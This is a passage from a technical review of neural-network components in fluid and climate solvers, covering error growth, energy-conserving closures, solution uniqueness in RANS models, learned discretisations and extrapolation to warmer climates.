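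The spectrum error is a rough measure. Wu and Lele warn that it can penalise excessive damping more than a build-up of energy in the smallest eddies, although the build-up is usually more dangerous. They therefore also inspected the spectra and found such a build-up with the first network in both solvers.

Their explanation is that a coarse solver averages the flow differently from the training data. Its effective averaging depends on the grid and the numerical method, so the network receives unfamiliar inputs from the first step, and the correct stresses differ too. Training on two kinds of averaging makes the network less dependent on either. The three-input version leaves out two quantities that contain higher powers of the velocity gradients and are more sensitive to such differences. Combining these remedies does not always help, however. In the second solver, three-input networks did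 better when trained on one kind of averaging (7.56) than on two (10.97).

Wu and Lele deliberately left out the errors that build up as a run advances. Their results show that an offline score can fail to predict online behaviour even without those errors, but they do not show how long a run will last.

### Moving the correction inside the time step

A corrector normally adds its output directly to the state. Wei and colleagues' Indirect Neural Corrector (INC) instead adds its output to the right-hand side of the equation, alongside the physical terms, before the classical code takes the time step. They argue that this greatly reduces error growth.

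The argument is easiest to follow for a single quantity u that obeys du/dt = f(u), with the simple time step new u = u + Δt f(u). Let a be an error in the state and b an error in the right-hand side. The step then gives

new u + error = (u + a) + Δt [f(u + a) + b].

If a is small, f(u + a) is approximately f(u) + Ja, where J is the slope of f. Subtracting the exact step leaves

error = (1 + ΔtJ)a + Δt b.

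The state error enters in full, while the error in the right-hand side enters multiplied by the time step. Afterwards both grow by the same factor, 1 + ΔtJ, at every step. Wei and colleagues add up the errors from all the steps and replace J by L, the largest size it can have. This gives an upper bound for each kind of error. If a and b are equally large, the ratio of the two bounds is

(1 + ΔtL)/Δt = 1/Δt + L.

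For a time step of 0.01 and L = 1, errors in the state would do 101 times as much damage.

Wei and colleagues compared INC with direct correctors that act before or after the classical step. In a 5,000-step test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional model, INC's R² (a measure of agreement with the reference, where 1 is perfect) was up to 159 percent higher than that of the corrector that acts after the step. The gain depended heavily on the type of network and was only about 3 percent for one type. For Burgers' equation, INC reduced the mean squared error by 39 to 99 percent.

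They also tried time steps at which the classical solver fails on its own:

| Test | Classical solver alone | R², correction after the step | R², correction before the step | R², INC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, long steps | Failed after 28 steps | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Flow past an obstacle, twice the usual CFL limit | Failed within 395 steps on average | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

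These runs finished with all three correctors, so INC's advantage here was accuracy. The evidence on stability comes from a three-dimensional turbulent channel. INC ran there at a CFL number of 1.6, where the other methods were unstable. INC also matched the turbulence statistics of a classical solver on a grid four times finer in each direction, and ran 330 times faster. Part of that speedup comes from the fine-grid solver's very short time steps, at a CFL number of 0.1.

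### Are the errors really of equal size?

The factor of 1/Δt comes from assuming that both kinds of correction have errors of the same size, but the two networks return numbers of very different sizes. To warm a cell by 0.02 degrees in a step of 0.01 seconds, a direct corrector returns 0.02, while an indirect one returns a heating rate of 2 degrees per second. If each is wrong by 1 percent, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.02. The solver multiplies the second by the time step, so both change the temperature by 0.0002 degrees. The ratio of the bounds is then 1 + ΔtL, which is 1.01 in the example above instead of 101.

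To support their formula, Wei and colleagues added random noise to either the state or the right-hand side, and the noise in the state did far more harm. But they made both kinds of noise the same size, which builds in the formula's assumption that the two errors are equally large. The experiment does not test whether this is true of trained networks.

The comparison with an existing method, CSM, is a better test. CSM corrects the state directly but multiplies the network's output by the time step, which removes the difference in size. INC still did better. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, R² was between 0.91 and 0.97 for INC and between 0.64 and 0.90 for CSM, depending on the type of network. For flow over a backward-facing step, INC's mean squared error was about 33 times smaller than CSM's.

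INC does perform better in these tests, but the factor of 1/Δt does not explain why. A more likely reason is that the classical code processes an indirect correction together with the physical terms, whereas a correction added after the step skips that processing. The indirect correction passes through the pressure solve in the incompressible flows, and through a formula that damps short waves in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky solver.

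For Burgers' equation this explanation is not available. The solver there uses the simple time step above, so INC amounts to

new u = u + Δt f(u) + Δt N(u),

where N is the network. This is a direct correction multiplied by the time step, except that the network reads the state from before the step. Its gains must come from the scaling, the different input or the way these affect training. Wei and colleagues did not run CSM on this equation, so their results cannot separate these effects.

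### Why slower growth is not a guarantee

The error formula treats the network's errors as fixed amounts that arrive from outside. In a real run they depend on the state, so the network also affects the growth factor. If J_N is the slope of the network's output, the factor for INC is

1 + Δt(J + J_N).

With a time step of 0.001 and J = −1, the classical part alone multiplies a disturbance by 0.999 at each step, as in the ripple example. If J_N is 2, the factor becomes 1.001. Shorter steps bring the factor closer to 1, but the run then needs more steps, so over 10 units of time the disturbance still grows by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

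A guarantee would need a bound on J_N for every state the solver might reach, and INC does not impose one. Wei and colleagues also assume small disturbances and a time step within the classical stability limit, but several of their tests exceed that limit. They expect INC to help less where the equation already damps disturbances strongly, or where an implicit scheme is stable at any time step.

### A closure that cannot add energy

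The energy method avoids having to follow individual disturbances. It tracks the total kinetic energy, which on an even grid is proportional to

E = ½ Σ u².

If the energy E cannot grow, every velocity stays bounded. McGreivy and Hakim therefore correct a network's output to control a quantity like E. Van Gastelen and colleagues instead design the closure so that its output cannot add energy.

Their closure has the form

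c = (K − Kᵀ)u − QᵀQu,

where u is the list of all velocities, K and Q are matrices that the program builds from the network's output, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The closure changes the energy at the rate uᵀc, which is the sum of each velocity times its rate of change. For the first part this gives

uᵀKu − uᵀKᵀu = 0,

because uᵀKu is a single number, and swapping rows and columns does not change a single number. The second part gives −uᵀQᵀQu = −‖Qu‖², the negative of a sum of squares. The closure's total contribution is therefore −‖Qu‖², which is never positive. The argument holds for any K and Q, and so for any network weights.

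The matrix K − Kᵀ is called skew-symmetric, and it moves energy around without creating any. With two velocities it has the form

du₁/dt = a u₂ and du₂/dt = −a u₁,

where the network chooses a. If the velocities are 3 and 1 and a is 5, they change at rates of 5 and −15. The energy changes at the rate 3 × 5 − 1 × 15 = 0. However, the sum of the velocities changes at a rate of −10, so this simple version does not conserve momentum. van Gastelen and colleagues solve this by building K from differences between neighbouring velocities, whose coefficients add up to zero. The rest of their solver also meets the energy condition, since its classical scheme moves energy around without creating it and viscosity only removes it.

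As with McGreivy and Hakim's correction, the proof covers only rates of change, so a finite time step can still raise the energy. Van Gastelen and colleagues use a four-stage Runge–Kutta method, which does not amplify an exchange like the one in the example as long as aΔt stays below about 2.8. But a has no upper limit because the network's last layer is linear, so the safe step length depends on the trained network.

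They trained the closure on five simulations of decaying two-dimensional turbulence, with a reference grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells and coarse grids of 32, 64 and 128 cells per side. The comparison included a solver without a closure and the Smagorinsky model, a classical closure that adds viscosity where the flow is strongly sheared. It also included two unconstrained networks, one that returned the closure term directly and one that returned a stress, which conserves momentum. To see how much depended on chance, they trained each network five times:

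| Closure | Unstable runs out of five |
|---|---|
| Network returns the closure term | 2 |
| Network returns a stress | 3 |
| Skew-symmetric network | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the unconstrained networks, but conserving momentum clearly did not make the second one stable. The solver without a closure was also stable, so the skew-symmetric design preserves a guarantee that the classical solver had.

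The drawback of the skew-symmetric closure is too much damping. It can raise the energy in one place by lowering it in another, but it cannot add energy to the resolved flow as a whole, so it misses backscatter, the return of energy from unresolved eddies. On the 32-cell grid, where the exact closure term mostly adds energy, the skew-symmetric closure was less accurate than no closure at all. On the 64-cell grid it had the smallest error for most of the run, but by the end its error was larger than those of the Smagorinsky model and the solver without a closure. Its energy spectrum was still the closest to the reference.

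van Gastelen and colleagues then applied the same networks, without retraining, to a flow driven by a steady force, for 500 units of time instead of the 5 in the training data. Both unconstrained networks failed soon after the start. Removing all backscatter from one of them made it stable but too dissipative. The skew-symmetric closure gave a good prediction of both the mean energy and its fluctuations.

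An earlier one-dimensional design allows backscatter while keeping the guarantee. In *Energy-Conserving Neural Network for Turbulence Closure Modeling*, van Gastelen, Edeling and Sanderse (2023) added variables that track the energy of the unresolved motion. The resolved flow can gain energy only if these variables lose the same amount, so the total cannot grow. The paper applies this method to Burgers' equation and the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a model of water waves. How to define the extra variables in two or three dimensions is still an open question.

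### Long runs with learned atmospheric physics

No comparable energy proof covers the networks that compute clouds and convection in atmospheric models. Their developers rely on limits for individual outputs and on long test runs. In earlier simulations of ocean-covered planets, networks for these processes often became unstable, while random forests remained stable. A random forest averages outputs from its training data, so its predictions cannot fall outside their range.

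Three projects from 2026 report runs of ten years or more. Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) ran the mildest test in *climt-paraformer*, replacing the convection scheme in a model of a single column of air. Their network is a transformer, which weighs the items in a sequence against one another, and it reads the column's recent history as well as its current state. It worked best with about 100 minutes of history and was less accurate with more. The program also sets the network's heating and moistening to zero above a fixed height.

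The network ran stably for ten simulated years, or about 526,000 steps. But a single column has no neighbours to exchange disturbances with, and Wang and colleagues trained the network on data from a run of the same model that had reached equilibrium. The network was therefore less likely to receive inputs unlike its training data than it would be in a global model.

Levine, Mooers and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model*, replaced the deep convection scheme in CAM6, a global climate model from the United States. They trained the network on 34 days of a simulation that resolves individual storms, and the hybrid model then ran stably for 15 simulated years. Several features restrict what the network can do:

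- It returns vertical fluxes for the transport of heat and moisture, and these are zero at the top and bottom of the column.
- Where its output would make the amount of water negative, the code resets the water to a tiny positive value and adjusts the energy to match.
- It acts only when the air is unstable enough for deep convection and the predicted rainfall is positive.
- Classical code still handles radiation, turbulence and the other cloud processes.

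The run used all of these features together, so its success does not show which ones were necessary. Levine and colleagues did not retune the rest of the model. Average rainfall became somewhat less accurate, but the timing and intensity of rain improved.

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, trained a network to compute cloud microphysics (the formation and growth of droplets, ice, rain and snow) in the global climate model ICON. The training data came from 12 days of a simulation with a 5-kilometre grid, averaged to the climate model's 80-kilometre grid. The model crashed within days without a rule to keep the amounts of water and ice from becoming negative, but ran for several years with it. It completed ten years once the code also kept the network's outputs within the range observed in training for similar conditions.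 These limits typically acted on fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points per step, so a few bad values were enough to end a run.

Conservation was less important for stability. When Sarauer and colleagues made the model conserve water exactly in every grid cell, it remained stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. They left this constraint out of the final version. The classical scheme balances water over a whole column, because rain and snow fall from one cell to the next.

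They also varied the amount of training data and the size of the network:

| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Length of stable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.681 | 2 months |
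| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.713 | 2 years |

In Sarauer and colleagues' experiments, unlike Wu and Lele's, ranking the networks by offline score almost perfectly matches ranking them by how long they ran. The only exception is the network with a score of 0.713, which outlasted one with 0.722. Sarauer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability. The score does not show how much offline skill is enough for a stable run. The network that failed after six years and the one that completed ten differ by less than 0.01 in R², and both would have passed a five-year test.

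## Whether the modified equations have one solution, and whether a finer grid approaches it

A new closure changes the equation itself, unlike a new flux formula, which changes how the solver approximates it. Earlier proofs that the problem has exactly one solution and that small errors have small effects then no longer apply. This matters most for steady flows, where the solver searches for a velocity field that satisfies the equations instead of following the flow through time. The solver may find no such field, or it may find one of several.

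Engineers usually compute steady turbulent flows with the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe the time-averaged flow. The averaging leaves an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which a closure model has to supply.

### Small errors in the stress, large errors in the velocity

An almost perfect Reynolds stress can still give a badly wrong velocity. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) showed this without a network in *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned*. They took the stresses from very fine simulations of flow between two parallel walls, inserted them into the RANS equations as fixed numbers, and solved for the mean velocity. The friction Reynolds number in the table, Re_τ, is based on friction at the wall.

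| Re_τ | Largest stress error | Largest velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.43% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.23% | 5.48% |
| 5,200 | 0.41% | 35.1% |

The balance of forces in the channel explains the last row. In units where the density, the wall stress and half the channel's width all equal 1, the viscous stress and the Reynolds stress τ at distance y from the wall must add up to 1 − y:

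(1/Re_τ) dU/dy + τ = 1 − y.

The solver therefore finds the slope of the velocity U by multiplying 1 − y − τ by Re_τ. If τ is too low by 0.001 everywhere, the slope is too high by 0.18 at Re_τ = 180 and by 5.2 at Re_τ = 5,200. Added up from the wall to the centre, these slope errors make the centre velocity too high by the same amounts. The logarithmic law for wall flow gives centre velocities of about 18 and 26, so the errors are 1 percent and 20 percent.

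Wu and colleagues measure this amplification with a local condition number, which gives an upper bound on how much a given relative error in the turbulent force can change the velocity at each point. This number rises from about 1 at the lowest Reynolds number to about 100 at the highest. The usual condition number of the solver's matrix can't be used to detect the problem, because it is the same for all the flows on a given grid.

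Their remedy splits the stress into ν_t dU/dy, where ν_t is the eddy viscosity, and a remainder. The solver computes the first part from the velocity it is solving for, so it divides an error in the remainder by 1/Re_τ + ν_t instead of 1/Re_τ. Halfway to the centre at Re_τ = 5,200, ν_t is about 0.1, roughly 500 times the fluid's own viscosity. A stress error of 0.001 there changes dU/dy by about 0.01 instead of 5.2. With this treatment, the computed velocity agreed well with the fine simulation.

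In *Deep Structured Neural Networks for Turbulence Closure Modelling*, McConkey, Yee and Lien (2022) made the same comparison for flow over a row of hills. The fixed stress gave about ten times the velocity error of the split version. It may have needed a cruder numerical scheme to stay stable, which would account for part of the difference. They also required ν_t to be non-negative, because a negative total viscosity can make the solver's iteration diverge.

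### Eddy viscosity and the slope of the stress curve

In these tests the stress or the eddy viscosity stayed fixed while the solver computed the velocity, but a neural closure recomputes its output every time the velocity changes. *Well-posedness of neural turbulence closures and tangent dissipation* (Zhang and Karniadakis, 2026) analyses this coupled problem and finds that a non-negative eddy viscosity does not ensure a unique solution.

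Let S = dU/dy be the shear. The eddy viscosity is the ratio τ/S, but a small change in the flow changes the stress in proportion to the slope dτ/dS. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a network has learned τ = S/(1 + S²), and the fluid's own viscosity is 0.1. The eddy viscosity is 1/(1 + S²), which is always positive, but the stress rises only until S = 1 and then falls. If the balance of forces requires a total stress of 0.6 at some point, then

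0.1 S + S/(1 + S²) = 0.6.

This has three solutions. At S = 1 the two terms are 0.1 and 0.5, at S = 2 they are 0.2 and 0.4, and at S = 3 they are 0.3 and 0.3. The solver could return any of the three without a warning. Zhang and Karniadakis point to a known parallel in viscoelastic fluids, where a model with this kind of stress curve can have several steady flows in the same channel.

The example closure never adds energy to the mean flow, because τ always has the same sign as S. An energy guarantee like that of van Gastelen and colleagues can therefore keep a run bounded without making the steady solution unique. A better iterative method changes how quickly the solver reaches a solution, and perhaps which one it reaches, but not how many solutions exist.

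### A condition that guarantees exactly one solution

Zhang and Karniadakis write the equations as

R(U) = N(U) + F(U) = 0,

where N contains the original terms and F is the closure. Their theorem requires R to push back against every small change in the velocity, with a strength of at least m times the size of the change, where m is greater than zero. This must hold at every possible velocity field, and neither N nor F may ever amplify a change. Under these conditions, the equations have exactly one solution, and

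error ≤ residual / m.

The residual is what remains when the true mean flow is put into the modified equations, and the error is the distance between the true flow and the computed one.

The main step of the proof is short. Move in a straight line from one velocity field to another. R pushes back at every point on the way, so in total it changes by at least m times the distance. Two solutions both have R = 0, so the distance between them must be zero. Between the computed flow, where R = 0, and the true flow, R changes by exactly the residual, so the distance is at most the residual divided by m. (A separate argument shows that a solution exists.)

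In the channel, the fluid's viscosity alone gives m = (π/2)²/Re_τ, which is about 0.0137 at Re_τ = 180 and 0.00047 at Re_τ = 5,200. With a residual of 0.01, the error is at most 0.73 at Re_τ = 180 and at most 21 at Re_τ = 5,200. The second bound is comparable to the velocity itself. A closure that added 0.2 to m would lower it to 0.05.

The condition guarantees a single solution, but equations that fail it may still have one. It requires that the original terms, too, never amplify a change. The channel meets this requirement because viscosity is the only original term that depends on the velocity. In most engineering flows, the fluid also carries its own momentum from place to place, which can amplify disturbances. A damping closure still helps in those flows, but it no longer guarantees exactly one solution. Zhang and Karniadakis illustrate this with examples in which x is a single number.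 If N(x) = x and F(x) = −x, the closure damps every change, but R is zero for every x, so every number is a solution. If N(x) = x + 1 instead, R is always 1 and there is no solution.

### Five closures in a channel

Zhang and Karniadakis then trained five kinds of closure on channel data at five Reynolds numbers from 180 to 5,200. They trained each kind ten times from different random weights, which gives 50 cases per closure. They counted a solution as accurate if its velocity error was below 5 percent. In a separate test at Re_τ = 1,000, they started the solver from 10,000 different velocity profiles, using one trained network of each kind.

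| What the network supplies | Fitting error at Re_τ = 2,000 | Converged, of 50 | Accurate, of 50 | Different solutions from 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent force | 0.64% | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| Turbulent force, trained with a penalty | 1.03% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Stress | 0.28% | 15 | 0 | 93 |
| Stress with a non-negative slope | 0.62% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Non-negative eddy viscosity and an extra force | 0.10% | 13 | 5 | 4 |

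The closure with the smallest fitting error converged in only 13 cases, and 8 of those solutions were wrong. The force closure with the penalty had the largest fitting error, yet it always led to an accurate flow. An offline score such as fitting error can therefore be misleading even for a steady problem, where errors don't build up over time.

In the constrained stress closure, the network outputs the slope dτ/dS, a final function keeps the slope from going negative, and the code integrates it from zero shear to get the stress. This design was the most accurate, with mean velocity errors between 0.02 and 0.50 percent. The penalty is a soft constraint against the force closure amplifying changes, applied at the true velocity profile and at the same profile scaled down to 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. These profiles range from still fluid, one of the solver's two starting points, to the true flow. This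 may partly explain why the penalized force closure always converged. Its worst error was 4.48 percent, just inside the threshold.

The theorem does not cover either trained closure. The constrained stress closure controls how the stress responds to shear, but its network also takes velocity as an input, and nothing limits how the stress responds to velocity. Even the sign of the slope is guaranteed only if the integral is exact, and the code approximates it with eight points. The penalty applies only at the sampled profiles.

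The evidence that each constrained closure has a single solution therefore comes from the 10,000 starts. It is encouraging but incomplete, because only 5,617 starts reached a solution with the penalised closure and 4,024 with the constrained stress, and the failed searches do not rule out further solutions. All five Reynolds numbers were also in the training data, so the perfect scores are no evidence about new flows.

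The sign of the slope does not fully explain the failures of the eddy-viscosity closure. At the true flow, the slope was negative in some trained networks, as low as −0.35 times the fluid's own viscosity. The slope plus the fluid's viscosity was still positive, so the cause must lie in the network's behaviour at other velocities or in its extra force.

### Why refining the grid may not help

The solver computes its solution on a grid, and that solution may not approach the exact one as the cells shrink. Engineers usually check this with a mesh study, repeating the calculation on finer and finer grids. With a second-order scheme, halving the cell width should divide the error by four. If the results follow this pattern, the engineer can estimate the remaining error, but a program that solves the wrong equations can also pass the test.

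When a network is fitted at one cell size, refining the grid is not guaranteed to reduce the error. A finer grid resolves some of the motions that a sub-grid closure was trained to replace, so the solver counts their effect twice unless the closure's output changes with the cell size. *A data-driven learned discretization approach in finite volume schemes* describes the accuracy of reconstructed derivatives as inseparable from the mesh size. In Gueyffier's supersonic solver, the network helped most at the cell size used in training and much less on a finer grid.

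Training a new network for every grid does not make the mesh study meaningful again, because the study then compares different schemes and does not show how any one of them behaves under refinement. In one series of tests in *Neural Network-Assisted Refinement of Traditional Schemes for One-Dimensional Scalar Conservation Laws*, the error fell from 0.0073 to 0.0017 as the grid grew from 33 to 257 points. Each of the four grids had its own learned limiter, and the limiters became less aggressive on finer grids.

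### Moment conditions for a three-point derivative

A developer can make a learned derivative formula consistent by restricting its coefficients. Write h for the distance between grid points, and suppose a network estimates the slope u′ at a point as

a u(x − h) + b u(x) + c u(x + h).

Replacing the two outer values with their Taylor series turns this into

(a + b + c) u + h(c − a) u′ + ½h²(a + c) u″ + further terms.

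The result should be u′, so each of the other terms should vanish. This gives the moment conditions:

- a + b + c = 0, so that a constant field has no slope.
- h(c − a) = 1, so that a straight line has the right slope.
- a + c = 0, so that a parabola has the right slope too.

All three together leave only one formula, the central difference (u(x + h) − u(x − h))/(2h), and the network has nothing to learn. If the developer imposes only the first two, as Bar-Sinai and colleagues did, one number s remains free:

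a = (s − ½)/h, b = −2s/h, c = (s + ½)/h.

The leading error is s h u″. The network can set s to 0, which gives the central difference, to −½, which gives the upwind formula when the flow comes from the left, or to anything in between. As long as s stays within fixed limits, this error shrinks in proportion to h, so the formula is consistent whatever the network's weights are. With more points, the developer can impose more conditions and still leave the network some freedom.

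Small violations matter more as the grid gets finer. If h(c − a) is 1.001 instead of 1, every slope is 0.1 percent too steep, and refining the grid does not remove that error. If a + b + c is 0.001/h instead of 0, the error is 0.001 u/h, which doubles each time h halves.

### Approximate and exact consistency

Two methods from the same research group show the difference in practice. Both replace the grid with scattered points, which suit complicated shapes, and use a network that takes the positions of a point's neighbours and returns the weights of a derivative formula.

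Gerken Starepravo, Fourtakas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mesh-Free Discrete Differential Operators with Self-Supervised Graph Neural Networks*, impose the moment conditions only as a penalty during training. The trained network, called NeMDO, violates them by less than 0.0001 for first derivatives and by about 0.0004 to 0.0005 for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives. The violations are around a hundred times as large in smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a popular classical method that needs little computation. NeMDO's first derivative converged at about second order over the tested range, but the error of its Laplacian levelled off near 0.001 and then grew in proportion to 1/h as the point spacing h shrank. Computing a second derivative involves dividing by h², so the small multiple of the slope left over from the violated conditions becomes an error proportional to 1/h.

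Gerken Starepravo, Broadley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spectrally Optimised Mesh-Free Discretisations*, turn the penalty into a hard constraint. Their method, SpeND, treats the moment conditions as linear constraints on the weights and corrects the network's output with the same kind of projection that restores a conserved total. The corrected weights satisfy the conditions to within rounding whatever the network returns, unless the points are arranged so that the conditions become redundant. In two dimensions, second-order consistency takes five conditions, so a neighbourhood of 30 points leaves about 25 weights free. Training uses this freedom to make the formula accurate over a wide range of wavelengths. The developers could also raise the order without retraining the network, by adding conditions to the projection.

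SpeND converged at the expected second order on a Poisson problem, the kind of equation that gives the pressure in an incompressible flow. On the finest set of points, its error was 7 and 28 times smaller than the errors of two established classical methods with the same order and number of neighbours. In the solver tests at fine resolution, it also reached a given error 3 to 20 times faster than those methods, but the time needed to compute the weights made it less competitive at coarse resolution.

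Exact moment conditions give consistency, but the Lax theorem also requires stability. In a test with Burgers' equation, one of the classical methods satisfied the same conditions and still blew up at every resolution except the coarsest. SpeND finished every run, but its training only penalises formulas that amplify waves, which does not prove stability. Because its weights depend only on the positions of the points, an engineer solving a linear equation on fixed points can check stability with classical tools before the run. This is harder when the weights change with the solution, as in Bar-Sinai and colleagues' solver.

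### What a learned scheme gives up in smooth regions

A network that takes the solution as input faces a further difficulty, because cell averages do not determine the shape of the solution inside a cell. Suppose a wave moves right by half a cell per step, and three neighbouring cells have averages of 0, 0.5 and 1. In one step, whatever is in the right half of the middle cell crosses into the cell to its right. The average over that half is 0.625 if the profile is a straight line, but 1 if it is a sudden step in the middle of the cell. A formula that uses only the three cell averages gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Nasser and Adcroft (2026) argue in *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* that this is why learned schemes often do poorly on shapes that were not in their training data.

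Networks trained to compute the flux of a wave moving at constant speed performed differently depending on the shapes in their training data. Two networks were trained only on steps and then tested on a smooth sine wave. With one, the solution blew up after a few time steps, and with the other, the sine wave gradually turned into a square wave. Networks trained on random polynomials behaved like classical high-order schemes, with measured orders of accuracy of 3, 4 and 5 for three, four and five input cells, up to the finest grid of 2,560 points. The code rescales each group of input values to run from 0 to 1, so a finer grid does not produce inputs outside the training range.

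These networks do not satisfy the moment conditions exactly, so convergence should stop once the network's own error dominates. Nasser and Adcroft had trouble measuring the order of convergence with more than five cells for this reason. They concede that there seems little point in learning formulas that mathematicians can already derive, although the approach could avoid difficult derivations in several dimensions.

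Nasser and Adcroft trained 20 versions of a learned limiter, and the best of them preserved peaks and sharp fronts better than a classical limiter. It does this by slightly steepening nearly straight parts of the profile, which distorts smooth waves. On a smooth test wave, its average order of convergence was 1.78, against 1.96 for the classical limiter. Compared with the classical limiter's error, its error was 11 percent smaller with 160 grid points, almost the same with 640, and 58 percent larger with 2,560.

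## How large the errors become outside the training regime

Outside its training regime, a learned component may lose a little accuracy, be wrong by a factor of two or crash the solver. Researchers cannot tell which will happen from the training data alone, so they test hybrid solvers on warmer climates, higher Reynolds numbers and unfamiliar shapes, and measure the error.

### Why training data cannot fix the values elsewhere

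Suppose a network has to learn how a force depends on speed x, and the training data cover speeds from 0 to 2. The functions

x² and x² + c max(0, x − 2)²

are identical over this whole range for any number c. They have the same training loss and the same score on any test from that range. At speed 4 they give 16 and 16 + 4c, and 16 + 4c can be any number at all. More data between 0 and 2 would not help.

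Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026) argue in *BEACONS* that infinitely many functions agree on the training region, and nothing ensures that training finds the right one. In classical interpolation, too, a polynomial that fits closely on an interval can diverge rapidly outside it. Some researchers believe that deep networks favour simple functions, which would narrow the choice. Gorard and colleagues reply that simplicity is only one possible criterion for a correct extrapolation. A classical code is safer in untested conditions, because its theorems on conservation and stability still apply there.

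When a network takes several inputs, a case can be new even if each input is familiar on its own. If the training data contain only warm, humid columns of air and cold, dry ones, a warm, dry column is a new combination. It lies outside the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted means of the training inputs. Networks tend to be reliable inside or near this hull and often fail far from it.

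### How a run leaves the training regime

A run can leave the training regime in several ways:

- The physical parameters change, for example the Reynolds number or the temperature of the sea. The error of Gueyffier's supersonic solver nearly doubled at Mach 4.
- The geometry changes, as when an engineer applies a closure trained on cylinders to a wing.
- The boundaries are of a new type. A network trained in a periodic box has never received inputs from next to a wall.
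- The grid size changes, and with it the differences between neighbouring cells that many networks take as input.
- The hybrid solver itself produces states that the training data did not contain.

The last of these can happen even if the engineer changes nothing, and it affects steady simulations as well as time-dependent ones. In *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training*, Zhang, Käufer and colleagues (2026) trained a closure on smooth velocity fields around a cylinder, then put it into a finite element solver. The velocity gradients in that solver jump from one element to the next and contain ripples about as wide as an element. The closure amplified the ripples, and the solver had still not converged after 500 iterations. When the code smoothed the gradients before passing them to the closure, the solver converged in 117 iterations.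 But the result depends on the smoothing width. The drag coefficient rose from 1.10 to 1.35 over the range of widths tried, compared with a reference value of 1.21.

### Why constraints do not limit the size of the error

If a network multiplies every heat flux in the first section's metal rod by a factor a, which should be 1, neighbouring cells still share each flux, so the rod conserves heat. With r = 0.1, the effective value of r becomes 0.1a, which stays between 0 and ½ when a is between 0 and 5. New temperatures then stay within the range of the old ones, and the run is stable. A hot spot could therefore spread five times too fast, or not at all, without violating heat conservation, the temperature bounds or stability.

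The constraints imply some bound on the error. If every temperature must lie between 0 and 100 degrees, no temperature can be wrong by more than 100 degrees, but that bound is too loose to be useful. The constraints mainly exclude certain kinds of wrong answer, such as a rod that creates heat or a gas with negative pressure. Excluding these can make a bad result harder to notice, because the run no longer crashes.

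### Learned convection in a warmer climate

In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) used two neural networks to replace the scheme for deep convection, the process behind tall storm clouds, in the global atmosphere model ARP-GEM. One network estimates whether convection is active in a column of air, and the other computes the heating and moistening. They trained both to reproduce the model's classical scheme, using one simulated year of the present climate. They then made the sea surface 4 degrees warmer everywhere, ran the hybrid model for five years, and compared it with a run of the classical model in the same warm climate.

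Air at 32 °C can hold about a quarter more water vapour than air at 28 °C, so the warm run contains humidities beyond the training range. Relative humidity, the vapour present as a fraction of the maximum the air can hold, has nearly the same distribution in both climates. Germain and colleagues therefore trained a second version that takes relative humidity as input instead of absolute humidity.

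With absolute humidity as an input, the rainfall error rose by half, from 0.651 millimetres a day in the present climate to 0.976 in the warm one. Using relative humidity instead lowered the warm-climate error to 0.845, removing about 40 percent of the increase. It also cut the error in outgoing heat radiation from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre. Predictions of solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere became less accurate, possibly because the model produced too much liquid water in clouds. Temperature and other inputs still differed between the climates, so changing one input could not remove the whole error.

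The classical model's rainfall differs from present-day observations by about 1 millimetre a day. The network's error in the warm climate is about as large, and it adds to whatever error the classical scheme has there. All of these runs were stable for five years, so checking stability would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

Earlier hybrid models often failed altogether. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, used networks for both convection and radiation on a simulated planet covered by ocean. They trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs, and then ran them in a climate 4 degrees warmer than the one in the training data:

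| Inputs that describe the air | Runs that lasted a full year |
|---|---|
| Absolute humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity and the previous step's heating and moistening | 14% |

The networks with wind, ozone and the sun's angle survived most often, although their offline errors in the warm climate were larger than those of the networks with relative humidity alone. Lin and colleagues do not give survival rates for the original climate, so some of these failures may be unrelated to the warming. They conclude that better inputs help but do not remove the need for training data from several climates. Germain and colleagues had no stability problems, but they replaced only one process and caution that replacing others could cause instability.

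The most favourable result comes from Google Research's NeuralGCM. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran it with seas 1 to 4 degrees warmer. They treat 3 and 4 degrees of warming as outside the training regime because sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year. Average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based climate models, but warming high in the atmosphere and changes in the circulation of the stratosphere differed from those models' results.

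Chen and colleagues note that NeuralGCM had departed from the expected response at 4 degrees of warming in a 2024 test. They also cite a study that credits the classical part of the model, which computes the large-scale motion of the air, with keeping the response to warming realistic. If so, NeuralGCM is weak evidence that networks extrapolate well by themselves. Because there are no observations of such a warm climate, the test can only show agreement with other models. Similar global averages can also hide regional errors that cancel.

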